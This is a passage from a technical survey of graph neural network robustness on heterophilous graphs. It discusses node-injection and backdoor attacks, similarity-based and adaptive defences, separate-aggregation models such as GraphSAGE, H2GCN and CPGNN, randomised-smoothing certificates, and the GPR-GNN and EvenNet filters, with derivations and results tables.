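Here $\tau$ is the target's node-centric homophily, $\gamma$ is the margin by which an MLP classifies it correctly, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are non-negative scaling factors. Leaving the node's link to itself out of $d$ does not affect the argument. A target that closely resembles its neighbours has a large $\tau$, so the attacker needs a very dissimilar node, which a filter can catch. As $\tau$ falls, the limit rises towards zero and a less dissimilar node is enough. The derivation assumes that neighbours count as evidence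 for their own class, so it may not apply to a model that has learned a heterophilous pattern.

### HAO on Chameleon and Squirrel

Chen and colleagues tried the same attacks on Chameleon and Squirrel. Both graphs are close to randomly wired, and the versions used contain duplicate nodes. On Chameleon, the best similarity-based defence had the same accuracy, 61.89%, on the clean graph and under PGD, which suggests that it removed all the harmful edges. Adding HAO to PGD lowered its accuracy to 52.78%, and ATDGIA with HAO lowered it to 36.93%, well below the MLP's 50.15%.

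The defence's clean accuracy is almost 12 points above the MLP's, so it must have kept useful edges. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, however, GNNGuard deleted the whole graph. The lower threshold of 0.05 may be one reason for the difference. The features may also differ, since Chen and colleagues report an average node-centric homophily of 0.62 on Chameleon, close to their 0.59 on Cora, while Luan and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.015 between linked Chameleon articles. These results are hard to reconcile, even though the first measure uses whole neighbourhoods and the second uses single pairs. Chen and colleagues rescaled features in their main experiments, which could account for much of the gap.

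On Chameleon, HAO's similarity reward makes four of the five attacks stronger, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, but makes PGD weaker overall. Averaged over all models, accuracy under PGD is 33.24% without HAO and 38.00% with it.

HAO affects similarity-based defences less on Squirrel, lowering their best accuracy by at most about four points. But the attacker could add only 2.3% more edges on Squirrel, compared with 19% on Chameleon, so the two results are little evidence of which graph is easier to defend.

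### What "unnoticeable" should mean under heterophily

Chen and colleagues want injected edges to look as though they could have appeared naturally. Their example is that medical papers rarely cite linguistics papers. Making an injected node more similar to its neighbours usually makes it look more natural on a homophilous graph, but can make it look less natural under strong heterophily.

Suppose every genuine edge joins a bot to a human, and features follow the model in the theorem. Every node then has a node-centric homophily of −1. An injected node attached to a bot also has a value of −1 if its features are human-like, but +1 if they are bot-like. HAO maximises similarity between neighbours, so it favours the bot-like node. This conflicts with the definition HAO is meant to satisfy, which requires the homophily distribution to stay unchanged.

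An attack can also do damage by making neighbours more similar. A one-layer linear GNN trained on this graph learns that bots have human neighbours, so an attacker who wants a bot misclassified should attach a bot-like node to it. Ordinary optimisation would then increase similarity even if the attack objective did not reward it. The proof that similarity falls assumes positive weights, which this model does not have. A similarity-based defence would delete the genuine edges and keep the injected one, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. With two layers, a node receives information from its own class, so a dissimilar injected node would do the damage instead.

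A better test for such graphs would check whether the new edges follow the graph's own pattern of connections, including which classes link to which. The distribution of $h_u$, Chen and colleagues' measure, cannot fully capture this, because links from students to courses and links from students to projects could have the same similarity but very different frequencies. Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to an older test that compares degree distributions, since one could shuffle all the nodes' features without changing any degrees.

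Mujkanovic and colleagues leave out such tests and limit only the number of changed edges. They regard a constraint on the degree distribution as a weak extra defence that attackers get around with little loss of power. They see unnoticeability as a stand-in for the requirement that a node's true class has not changed. Over-robustness also concerns whether the true class has changed, which cannot be determined from similarity alone on a heterophilous graph.

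### Attacks designed around a particular defence

HAO makes injected nodes more similar to their neighbours without using knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defence, and tested seven defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Three of the seven (GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN) compare nodes' features.

Mujkanovic and colleagues developed a first working attack on GCN-Jaccard in about half an hour. A hard threshold gives an attacker no gradient for the edges it removes, so a useful general technique is to switch the filter off while searching for harmful edges and restore it for the final test. Pro-GNN took more work because it learns a new graph during training. Their early attacks on it succeeded only if the defender trained with the same random seed. They solved this by optimising against several models trained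 with different seeds.

For attacks on the whole test set, they measured robustness as the area between the curve of accuracy against attack budget and the accuracy of an MLP, up to the point where the two cross. This score therefore excludes accuracy that a defence could reach without edges. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve. Across all seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Under attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

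Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard. A similarity filter cannot restore a genuine edge that the attacker has removed. Heavy filtering could make deletion attacks more damaging on a heterophilous graph. If only three of a node's 30 edges pass the filter, an attacker can cut the node off from its neighbours by deleting just those three.

Defences that do not compare features can also fail. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation, which is related to the spectral stage of GARNET. The adaptive attack on SVD-GCN favours edges that align with the graph's leading components, so the approximation keeps them. On Cora-ML, this attack reduced accuracy to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. This doesn't prove that GARNET would fail in the same way, but its good results on the Wikipedia networks come from attacks that were not designed to exploit the approximation.

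Mujkanovic and colleagues tested only homophilous citation networks and left open whether defences are even weaker on other graphs. *GPromptShield* (2026) concludes from such attacks that defences should not rely on hand-picked properties such as similarity. As an alternative, it describes training a detector on generated adversarial edges, treating them as out of distribution (unlike the original edges). Such a detector could in principle learn a heterophilous pattern, but it would still depend on real attacks resembling the ones used to train it.

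### Similarity in later attacks

Some later attacks leave similarity largely unchanged without optimising for it. *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which users add random noise to their features before sending them to a server, a method called local differential privacy. The attacker, who knows nothing about the targets' features, registers fake users, links one to each target, and sends extreme feature values that the privacy rules allow. On Cora, with 9% of the nodes targeted, this lowered a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 84.2% to 66.1%.

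He and colleagues compared similarity distributions before and after the attack, both between nodes and their neighbourhoods and across single edges. They found no significant difference, even though the attack aims to make the fake users as dissimilar as possible. They attribute this to the small scale of the changes and the careful choice of features and links. The privacy noise probably helps, because it makes genuine neighbours look dissimilar too. Heterophily creates a similar difficulty for a defender, since low similarity is no longer a sign of an attack. A distribution over the whole graph can also hide a few unusual edges, so the comparison is weaker evidence than testing the attack against a similarity-based defence.

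The injection attacks in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* mostly raised homophily, and they could halve a model's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges. The attacked graph classifiers had no similarity filter, so the result shows only that an injection attack can be powerful without lowering homophily.

Keeping neighbours similar can still weaken an attack. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) presents an attack that injects nodes with generated text, and reports that it works better on defended GNNs when the injected nodes are less similar to their targets. The attacker has to make the new text different enough to do damage but similar enough to go unnoticed.

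Backdoor attacks can work without changing edges. The attacker plants a trigger in some training nodes and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained model assigns this label to any node with the trigger. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SPEAR, which hides the trigger in existing nodes' features, against a defence called RIGBD. RIGBD looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply when it drops random edges. It kept the success rate of backdoors that attach new subgraphs below 15%, but SPEAR still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and more than 89% on most datasets.

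Pan and colleagues propose to detect both kinds of backdoor by measuring how similar each node is to its neighbourhood, using nearly the same measure as Chen and colleagues. They offer a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers this similarity on average. The table shows how much the similarity fell under SPEAR. Flickr is a network of images from a photo-sharing site.

| Graph | Clean nodes | Nodes with a SPEAR trigger |
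|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.176 | 0.121 |
| Pubmed | 0.264 | 0.089 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.310 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.814 | 0.085 |

The difference is very large on ogbn-arxiv but almost disappears on Flickr, even though SPEAR does not appear to include a reward for similarity like HAO's. Pan and colleagues' defence, CoGBD, tries to reconstruct each node's features from its neighbourhood, treats nodes with large errors as suspicious, and trains the model to be less confident about them. They report that it greatly reduces the success of both kinds of backdoor while keeping competitive clean accuracy. On a heterophilous graph, CoGBD would need to learn how dissimilar neighbours normally relate, or it could flag many genuine nodes because they differ from their neighbours.

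## Models that keep a node's own features apart from its neighbours'

A model can limit how much neighbours change a node's representation while keeping every edge, rather than trying to recognise the attacker's edges. This approach comes from research on heterophily, which aimed for accuracy on clean graphs. Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that it also makes models harder to attack.

### Separate aggregation in GraphSAGE and H2GCN

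A GCN treats each node as one of its own neighbours, averages them all and multiplies the result by a single weight matrix. With separate aggregation, a model processes the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors by different functions and combines the results afterwards:

$$r_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ENC}\Big(\mathrm{AGGR}_1\big(r_v^{(k-1)},\dots,r_v^{(0)}\big),\ \mathrm{AGGR}_2\big(\{r_u^{(k-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\big)\Big).$$

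Here $r_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, and the neighbourhood $N(v)$ excludes $v$ itself. $\mathrm{AGGR}_1$ can take vectors from earlier layers as input through skip connections. The most useful of these is $r_v^{(0)}$, which depends only on the node's own features, so changes to edges cannot affect it.

GraphSAGE had this structure before heterophily became a research topic. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, designed it to classify nodes that were absent during training, such as new posts on a website. With averaging over neighbours, each layer computes

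$$h_v^{k}=\sigma\left(W\left[h_v^{k-1}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{mean}_{u\in N(v)}\,h_u^{k-1}\right]\right),$$

where $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end. Splitting $W$ into the columns that multiply each half gives an equivalent form,

$$h_v^{k}=\sigma\left(W_{\mathrm{own}}h_v^{k-1}+W_{\mathrm{nbr}}\,\mathrm{mean}_{u\in N(v)}\,h_u^{k-1}\right).$$

Joining the vectors therefore amounts to learning one weight matrix for the node and another for its neighbours. *Beyond Fixed Features* uses the same idea to build separated versions of GCN and of GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

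Separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours are useful when the neighbours are unlike the node. Suppose every edge joins class A, with feature +1, to class B, with feature −1. For a class A node with one neighbour, a GCN-style average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the two features cancel. GraphSAGE can learn a weight of 1 for the node and −1 for its neighbours, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.

Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, made separation the core of a model for heterophilous graphs, H2GCN. It first transforms each node's own features, $r_v^{(0)}=\sigma(x_vW_e)$. In each later round it sums over the direct neighbours $N_1$ and over the nodes exactly two steps away, $N_2$, and keeps the two sums apart:

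$$r_v^{(k)}=\Big[\sum_{u\in N_1(v)}\frac{r_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_{v,1}d_{u,1}}}\ \Big\Vert\ \sum_{u\in N_2(v)}\frac{r_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_{v,2}d_{u,2}}}\Big].$$

Here $d_{v,i}$ is the number of nodes in $N_i(v)$. The classifier takes the concatenated output of all the rounds, $[r_v^{(0)}\Vert r_v^{(1)}\Vert\dots\Vert r_v^{(K)}]$, as input. With two rounds, this vector has seven blocks of equal length, and an attack on edges can alter all of them except the first.

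*Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) credits H2GCN with introducing separation and says it gradually became a necessity for later methods. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, who proposed H2GCN, cite GraphSAGE as an earlier example. Their contribution was to explain why separation matters under heterophily and to test it there. The table shows percentage accuracy on synthetic graphs that use Cora's features.

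| Model | h = 0.1 | h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 37.1 | 84.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.9 | 85.1 |
| H2GCN | 76.9 | 88.3 |
| MLP | 74.9 | 71.7 |

At $h=0.1$, GraphSAGE beats the GCN by almost 36 points but is still slightly worse than the MLP. Most of its advantage over the GCN there comes from keeping the node's own features separate from its neighbours'. Real graphs show the same pattern. On Texas, GraphSAGE scored 82.4%, the GCN 59.5% and the MLP 81.9%.

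### CPGNN and the classes that normally link

CPGNN, from Zhu, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks with Heterophily*, separates the two sources of information in another way. An MLP or another model that does not assume homophily first estimates the probability of each class for every node. CPGNN subtracts $1/C$ from these probabilities, where $C$ is the number of classes, and calls the result the prior belief $\bar B^{(0)}$. Each layer then updates the beliefs by

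$$\bar B^{(k)}=\bar B^{(0)}+A\,\bar B^{(k-1)}\bar H .$$

The first term is a skip connection to the prior belief. $\bar H$ is a learned version of the compatibility matrix $H$, again centred around zero. The entry $H_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$'s edges that lead to class $j$. If $H$ is the identity matrix, so that every edge joins nodes of the same class, one layer reduces to a simplified GCN.

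Suppose 90% of edges in a social network join a bot to a human. Subtracting 0.5 from the entries of $H$ gives −0.4 for pairs of the same class and 0.4 for pairs of different classes. If the MLP assigns a neighbour a probability of 0.8 of being human, the neighbour's belief vector is (−0.3, 0.3) for (bot, human). Multiplying by $\bar H$ turns this into (0.24, −0.24), so a human neighbour counts as evidence that the account is a bot.

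This mechanism also limits the influence of a single adversarial neighbour. Even if the MLP assigned one class a probability of 1, the neighbour could contribute at most 0.4 in the first layer, however extreme its features. But CPGNN sums the contributions of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, so enough new edges can still outweigh the prior belief. A poisoning attack can also distort $\bar H$, because CPGNN first estimates it by counting edges in the graph it is given, using training labels where available and the MLP's predictions elsewhere.

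### Why separation limits an attack

Suppose a node has four genuine neighbours and one adversarial one. In a plain average with a self-loop, each of the six nodes has weight 1/6. If the model gives the node's own features a fixed weight of 0.5, the five neighbours share the other half equally, and the adversary's weight falls to 1/10.

In the earlier GCN-Jaccard example, the target and its four genuine neighbours each scored 1 and the adversarial paper scored −6, so the plain average was −0.17 and the prediction was wrong. With a weight of 0.5 on the target's own score and 0.1 on each neighbour's, the result is 0.5 + 0.1 × (4 − 6) = 0.3, which is correct. The model does not examine or delete the edge, so adding the word "data" to the adversarial paper would not help the attacker. Adding a second adversarial paper with the same score would, because it lowers the result to −0.3.

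A fixed weight also stops added neighbours from diluting a node's own features. In a plain average, going from four neighbours to eight lowers the weight of the node's own features from 1/5 to 1/9, whereas a fixed weight of 0.5 stays the same. If no neighbour could score below −1, the attacker in the example could never change the prediction just by adding edges, though six added edges to neighbours scoring −1 would change it under the plain average.

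With more layers, this protection weakens unless there is a skip connection. Two layers with an own weight of $\alpha$ compute

$$\big((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\big)^2=\alpha^2I+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\bar A+(1-\alpha)^2\bar A^2,$$

where $\bar A$ averages over the neighbours only. At $\alpha=0.5$, the guaranteed weight of the node's own features drops to 0.25, although some of their influence returns through neighbours. A skip connection to the input in the last layer would keep it at 0.5 or more.

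### Theorem 3 and its limit

Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this argument in the simplified setting of their theorems about single edges. Theorem 3 compares the plain average with the layer

$$\big((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\big)XW .$$

A harmful change to one edge raises the attack loss strictly less in this layer than in the plain average if $h>1/C$ and $\alpha>1/(1+d_a)$, where $d_a$ is the degree of the attacker's chosen partner. The natural threshold would use the target's degree $d$ instead, since the plain average gives a node's own features a weight of $1/(1+d)$. The two thresholds are the same if the degrees are equal. The proof also covers only a single layer, although the theorem presents the layers as parts of a two-layer network.

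If both nodes have degree $d$ and training has scaled the correct class's lead to 1, the proof implies that the most harmful new edge reduces that lead by

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d\,\lvert C g-1\rvert},\qquad g=\alpha+(1-\alpha)h .$$

Here $g$ is the total weight that the layer gives to the node's own class. For a graph like Cora, with $C=7$, $h=0.8$ and $d=4$, the loss is 0.25 with the plain average ($\alpha=0.2$) and 0.14 with $\alpha=0.5$.

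The theorem does not cover heterophilous graphs, where $h$ is below $1/C$, but its proof includes them. On these graphs, the comparison reverses when a node's degree exceeds $(C-1)/(1-hC)$, and giving the node's own features less weight than the plain average does reduces the damage. For Snap Patents, this threshold is about 12 neighbours.

The reversal happens because neighbours on such a graph point to other classes, while the node's own features point to its own class. In the plain average the two can almost cancel, leaving a margin so small that a single edge can change the predicted class. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues proved that, for the same reason, a layer using only the neighbours can tolerate larger differences between training and test data under strong heterophily than one that mixes in the node's own features.

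Giving a node's own features a large weight also avoids the cancellation. For Snap Patents, where $C=5$ and $h=0.134$, the formula gives the following losses. A loss above 1 changes the prediction.

| Own weight | Degree 5 | Degree 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neighbours only) | 2.42 | 0.61 |
| Plain average | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At degree 20, the proof's comparison favours a smaller weight on a node's own features because it considers only edges that damage both models. The harmful edge joins nodes of the same class under the plain average, but nodes of different classes when the own weight is 0.5. If the attacker can choose either kind, the larger weight is much safer, so the theorem's limit is less serious than it looks, at least in this simplified model. The model has only one weight matrix, so it cannot reverse the neighbours' evidence as GraphSAGE can.

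### Accuracy under Nettack and Metattack

Zhu and colleagues tested the design on real graphs. They chose Nettack's targets at random, because choosing nodes that a GCN classifies correctly would have favoured the GCN. The table gives percentage accuracy on 180 targets per graph after poisoning, where the number of changes for each target equals its number of neighbours. "Low-rank" means that the model replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation before training.

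| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.33 | 20.56 | 0.00 | 2.22 |
| GraphSAGE | 36.67 | 31.67 | 33.89 | 16.67 |
| H2GCN | 38.89 | 27.22 | 27.78 | 12.78 |
| CPGNN | 47.22 | 40.56 | 49.44 | 21.67 |
| GPR-GNN | 21.67 | 24.44 | 2.78 | 4.44 |
| FAGCN | 26.11 | 25.56 | 6.11 | 8.33 |
| APPNP | 58.33 | 56.11 | 36.67 | 25.00 |
| GNNGuard | 58.33 | 59.44 | 0.56 | 9.44 |
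| GCN, low-rank | 53.33 | 28.89 | 41.67 | 25.00 |
| GraphSAGE, low-rank | 71.67 | 67.78 | 60.00 | 26.67 |
| H2GCN, low-rank | 70.00 | 65.00 | 59.44 | 28.89 |
| MLP | 64.44 | 70.56 | 57.78 | 30.00 |

The six models whose only defence is separation all beat the GCN on every graph, but none beats the MLP on any. The benefit varies greatly. GPR-GNN and FAGCN, which learn how to filter information from neighbours, lose almost all their accuracy on FB100. CPGNN scores 49.44% there, about what random guessing would achieve with two equal classes, and falls to 15.56% under evasion. Most of the other separated models do better under evasion than under poisoning on FB100, so CPGNN's result depends unusually heavily on retraining.

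Combining separation with low-rank preprocessing works best. This may be because the approximation weakens irregular edges while the separate path preserves the node's own features. GraphSAGE with this preprocessing beats the MLP by seven points on Cora, but by only two points, or four targets, on FB100. On Snap Patents, the one strongly heterophilous graph in the test, the MLP beats every graph model in the table.

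The results are better when the attack spreads its changes over the whole graph. Under Metattack, with a budget of 20% of the edges, CPGNN reached 74.55% on Cora, compared with 31.98% for the GCN and 64.55% for the MLP. It also beat the MLP on FB100, by 61.58% to 56.56%, and narrowly on Citeseer and Snap Patents. H2GCN and GraphSAGE remained below the MLP on all four graphs.

### How much of the gain comes from own features

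A model can resist attacks on edges simply by relying more on the node itself. APPNP is the clearest case. It predicts classes from own features and then spreads the predictions over the graph, returning to the original predictions at each step:

$$R^{(k)}=(1-\alpha)\hat A R^{(k-1)}+\alpha R^{(0)} .$$

Zhu and colleagues set APPNP's $\alpha$ to 0.9, which makes it close to an MLP. On clean Cora, APPNP classified 72.2% of the targets correctly, against 64.4% for the MLP and 82.8% for the GCN. Much of its robustness therefore comes from using less information from the graph.

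This explanation does not fit GraphSAGE on Cora, where accuracy falls from 82.2% on the clean graph to 36.7% under attack. The model clearly relies on a node's neighbours. Separation lets a model give a node's own features a high weight but does not force it to. When neighbours are informative, training on a clean graph does little to make the model less dependent on them.

Training is more likely to favour a node's own features under heterophily. When Zhu, Heimann and colleagues removed parts of H2GCN in tests on synthetic graphs, removing the node's own features did the most harm under heterophily. When homophily was high ($h \geq 0.7$), the two-step neighbours mattered most and the node's own features mattered least.

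The low-rank GCN allows a rare direct test of giving a node's own features more weight, because its published description does not specify whether to add self-loops before or after approximating the graph. Adding them afterwards makes them much larger relative to the other entries, which gives the node's own features more weight. On Citeseer with a rank-5 approximation, the average self-loop was 22.3 times as large as the average other entry when added afterwards, and 9.0 times as large when added before.

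| Rank-5 GCN under Nettack poisoning | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loops added before | 44.44 | 33.33 | 41.67 |
| Self-loops added after | 64.44 | 60.00 | 41.67 |

Changing the order raised accuracy by 20 points on Cora and 27 on Citeseer, without separate weight matrices or any attempt to identify adversarial edges, but made no difference on FB100. Zhu and colleagues used the weaker version as their baseline because the stronger one already contains part of the design they were testing. For choosing between available defences, the stronger version is the better comparison. At rank 10 it reached 31.67% on Snap Patents, just above the MLP, though the difference is only three targets.

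### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change up to a given size can alter the model's prediction for a node. Zhu and colleagues obtained certificates by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. The certificate covers more edge changes when the vote is more one-sided. In the main test, each existing edge had a 40% chance of disappearing and each absent edge had a 0.1% chance of appearing. The certificates hold with 99% confidence.

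The score used to compare models adds up the shares of test nodes that are both correctly classified and certified, over all combinations of added and deleted edges. On Snap Patents, APPNP scored 3.54, which is 11.1 times the GCN baseline's 0.32 and the study's headline result. CPGNN and H2GCN scored about 4.5 times as much as the GCN, and GraphSAGE scored 2.2 times as much. On FB100, even APPNP scored only 1.7 times as much as the GCN.

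The model that gives 90% of its weight to predictions from a node's own features therefore gains the most. An MLP would receive a certificate for every node at any budget because it ignores edges, so a high score, like a low flip rate, doesn't show that a model uses the graph robustly.

The certificates also cover much smaller changes than the attacks make. When the smoothing only added edges, the average certificate on Snap Patents covered 0.86 added edges for APPNP and 0.08 for the GCN. On Cora, GPR-GNN's certificate score was more than twice CPGNN's, but its accuracy under Nettack was less than half of CPGNN's. Smoothing certifies the voting version of a model, whereas the attacks target the original.

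### Attacks designed for other models

A further weakness of the accuracy results is that Nettack chose its edges using a GCN as the surrogate. An edge that misleads a GCN may do less harm to a model that processes neighbours differently. This concern is greatest on FB100 and Snap Patents, where the GCN often misclassifies the nodes that Nettack uses as partners.

In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GraphSAGE was the most resilient of four undefended models on the homophilous graphs. Averaged over three graphs and budgets of one to five edges, Nettack flipped 44.8% of its targets under evasion when attacking GraphSAGE, compared with 48.5% for the next best model, GIN. Under poisoning, the rate was 48.0% for GraphSAGE and 53.4% to 57.4% for the others. But Nettack again used a GCN as its surrogate.

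Results on the larger citation network ogbn-arxiv suggest that the choice of surrogate matters. PR-BCD, which also used a GCN surrogate, beat the nearly random L¹D-RND in nine of ten tests on a GCN. On GraphSAGE, it lost to L¹D-RND in eight of ten tests and tied in one. An attack that is less effective than nearly random changes has transferred poorly, so GraphSAGE's low flip rates under PR-BCD are weak evidence of robustness.

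SGA, the strongest attack on that graph, reversed the ranking of the two models. With five changed edges under evasion, it flipped 71.3% of GraphSAGE's targets and 58.7% of the GCN's. SGA was not adapted to GraphSAGE either, because its surrogate was a simplified GCN. Separate aggregation evidently does not guarantee an advantage, even against attacks designed for other models.

An adaptive attack would optimise against the separated model directly. This should be easier than attacking GCN-Jaccard, because GraphSAGE and H2GCN have no hard threshold that blocks gradients. Versions with low-rank preprocessing have an additional risk, because adversarial edges that remain after the approximation in SVD-GCN would probably also remain when the same step is applied before GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE would then rely mainly on its separate path for a node's own features for protection.

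*RGDM* (2026) reports an adaptive test of a different kind of defence, a generative model that adds synthetic nodes to the graph and favours low-rank structure. The attacker knew the generator, the edge-selection rule and the downstream classifier. The classifier still performed better with RGDM than without it, but the paper cautions that tests at a fixed budget do not establish immunity to arbitrary adaptive attacks.

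RGDM's results on Chameleon and Actor are for ordinary Metattack. With 25% of edges changed, adding RGDM to LHS, which learns a more homophilous graph, raised accuracy by 2.4 points on Chameleon and 2.5 on Actor. It also raised accuracy on the clean graphs, by 1.7 and 2.9 points, so most of the improvement was present without an attack.

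## Learned graph filters and the use of even-length paths

GPR-GNN and FAGCN, the two models that lost almost all their accuracy on FB100 under Nettack, keep every edge and learn how much weight to give the information passed along it. A later model, EvenNet, ignores all paths of odd length in an attempt to correct a weakness of such learned filters.

### One weight for each path length

Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, introduced GPR-GNN. An MLP first turns each node's own features into a vector, which gives the matrix $H^{(0)}$. The model then spreads these vectors over the graph and adds up the results:

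$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^kH^{(0)}.$$

The term $\hat A^kH^{(0)}$ gathers information along paths of $k$ steps. GPR-GNN learns the weights $\gamma_k$, which can be negative, together with the MLP. A weighted sum of powers of $\hat A$ is called a polynomial graph filter. APPNP is a special case with fixed, positive weights.

The signs of the weights determine which graphs the filter suits. With two equal classes and no self-loops, each step multiplies the difference between the classes by $2h-1$, the factor from the earlier two-class example, so $k$ steps multiply it by $(2h-1)^k$. The whole filter therefore multiplies it by

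$$g(2h-1)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k(2h-1)^k .$$

If every edge joins nodes of the same class, all the powers equal 1, and positive weights reinforce one another. If every edge crosses classes, the powers alternate between 1 and −1, so the weights must alternate in sign too. GPR-GNN's learned weights fit this account. They were all positive on Pubmed and on the Photo product network, but switched between positive and negative on Squirrel. On Actor, where edges help little, the largest weight was $\gamma_0$, which applies to a node's own features.

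FAGCN, from Bo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks*, learns a weight for each edge instead:

$$h_i^{(l)}=\varepsilon h_i^{(0)}+\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}\,h_j^{(l-1)},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\tanh\big(g^\top[h_i\,\Vert\,h_j]\big).$$

The function tanh keeps $\alpha_{ij}$ between −1 and 1, so the model can add a neighbour's vector, subtract it or nearly ignore it. The first term adds back the node's own features in every layer. FAGCN could in principle give an adversarial edge a weight near zero. But it computes the weight from the vectors of the two nodes, so this works only if those vectors contain evidence that something is wrong with the edge.

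### Filters that no longer match the graph

A learned filter can fail when the graph changes after training. Suppose GPR-GNN has learned the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for paths of zero, one and two steps on a two-class graph with $h=0.92$. The filter multiplies the difference between the classes by $0.2+0.4(0.84)+0.4(0.84)^2\approx0.82$. On a graph with $h=0.08$, the one-step term becomes negative and the total drops to about 0.15, which removes most of the signal but leaves the noise from neighbours' features.

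In the EvenNet paper, Lei and colleagues tested this on synthetic graphs with 3,000 nodes, two classes and an average of five neighbours per node. They trained each model on one graph and tested it on another. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Train 0.92, test 0.92 | Train 0.92, test 0.08 | Train 0.08, test 0.08 | Train 0.08, test 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.92 | 57.24 | 56.92 | 59.24 |
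| GCN | 75.24 | 60.31 | 60.48 | 77.88 |
| FAGCN | 81.29 | 60.44 | 85.78 | 57.34 |
| GPR-GNN | 95.93 | 53.52 | 95.99 | 66.49 |
| EvenNet | 95.29 | 94.59 | 94.79 | 96.25 |

GPR-GNN is the best model when the training and test graphs match in homophily. When it is trained at $h=0.92$ and tested on a heterophilous graph, it does worse than the MLP, even though the validation graph used for tuning and early stopping had the same homophily as the test graph. A defender facing an unexpected attack would not have such a validation graph.

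However, the change in homophily is far larger than most attacks could produce. An attacker would have to replace 84% of a graph's edges to lower $h$ from 0.92 to 0.08 without changing the number of edges.

### Why EvenNet keeps only even powers

EvenNet has the same form as GPR-GNN but drops the odd powers:

$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2\rfloor}w_k\,P^{2k}\,t(X),\qquad P=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

Here $t(X)$ is the output of an MLP, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The propagation matrix $P$ must not contain self-loops. If it did, even powers would include odd-length paths again, since $(I+A)^2=I+2A+A^2$.

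Lei and colleagues took the idea from balance theory, which originated in the study of networks of friends and enemies. A friend of a friend is a friend, and so is an enemy of an enemy. With two classes, a two-step path ends in the class where it began if both edges stay within a class or both cross. The probability is

$$h^2+(1-h)^2,$$

which is 0.82 at both $h=0.9$ and $h=0.1$. The same symmetry holds for every even length, because $(2h-1)^k$ does not depend on the sign of $2h-1$ when $k$ is even.

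The EvenNet paper also tests a version that keeps the odd powers but penalises their weights, to check that these powers cause the failure. Trained at $h=0.82$ and tested at $h=0.18$, this version reached 78.1%, compared with 56.2% for GPR-GNN and 82.6% for EvenNet.

A theorem in the paper supports the design for two classes, assuming $h$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Averaged over these values, a single edge leads to the same class half the time and a two-step path two thirds of the time. Under this assumption, odd-length paths add variation but no reliable information.

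A defender usually knows more than this, because a citation network does not suddenly become heterophilous. For smaller shifts in homophily, even-length paths can be more fragile than single edges. With two classes, if an attack lowers $h$ from 0.9 to 0.8, the probability that a two-step path ends in the class where it started falls by 0.14, from 0.82 to 0.68, compared with 0.10 for a single edge. The two-step probability also falls more for any small decrease from a value of $h$ above 0.75. On a homophilous graph, a path that crosses an adversarial edge usually continues to another node of the wrong class, so skipping the adversarial neighbour itself helps little.

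The advantage of even-length paths is that they still work if homophily reverses. In the *Handbook*, Luan and colleagues give a different reason for using EvenNet, which is that odd-hop neighbours introduce noise on homophilous graphs. But at $h=0.9$, direct neighbours are a better guide to a node's class than two-step neighbours.

### More than two classes

An enemy's enemy need not be a friend when there are more than two sides. If there are $K$ equal classes and cross-class edges spread evenly over them, a two-step path ends in its starting class with probability

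$$h^2+\frac{(1-h)^2}{K-1}.$$

The table gives the values for five classes, where chance is 0.20.

| h | Same class after one step | Same class after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The symmetry between high and low homophily no longer holds. Two-step paths are a good guide to a node's class at $h=0.9$ but barely better than chance at $h=0.1$. Even when every edge connects different classes, only a quarter of two-step paths return to the starting class.

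Lei and colleagues also discuss several classes, and they prove that an even-length path is never less likely to end in its starting class than in any particular other class. For two steps, the difference between these probabilities is

$$\left(\frac{Kh-1}{K-1}\right)^2,$$

the square of the difference after one step. Squaring removes the minus sign, so two-step paths cannot mislead the classifier, but it also makes a small number much smaller. With five classes and $h=0.1$, the difference is −0.125 after one step and only 0.016 after two.

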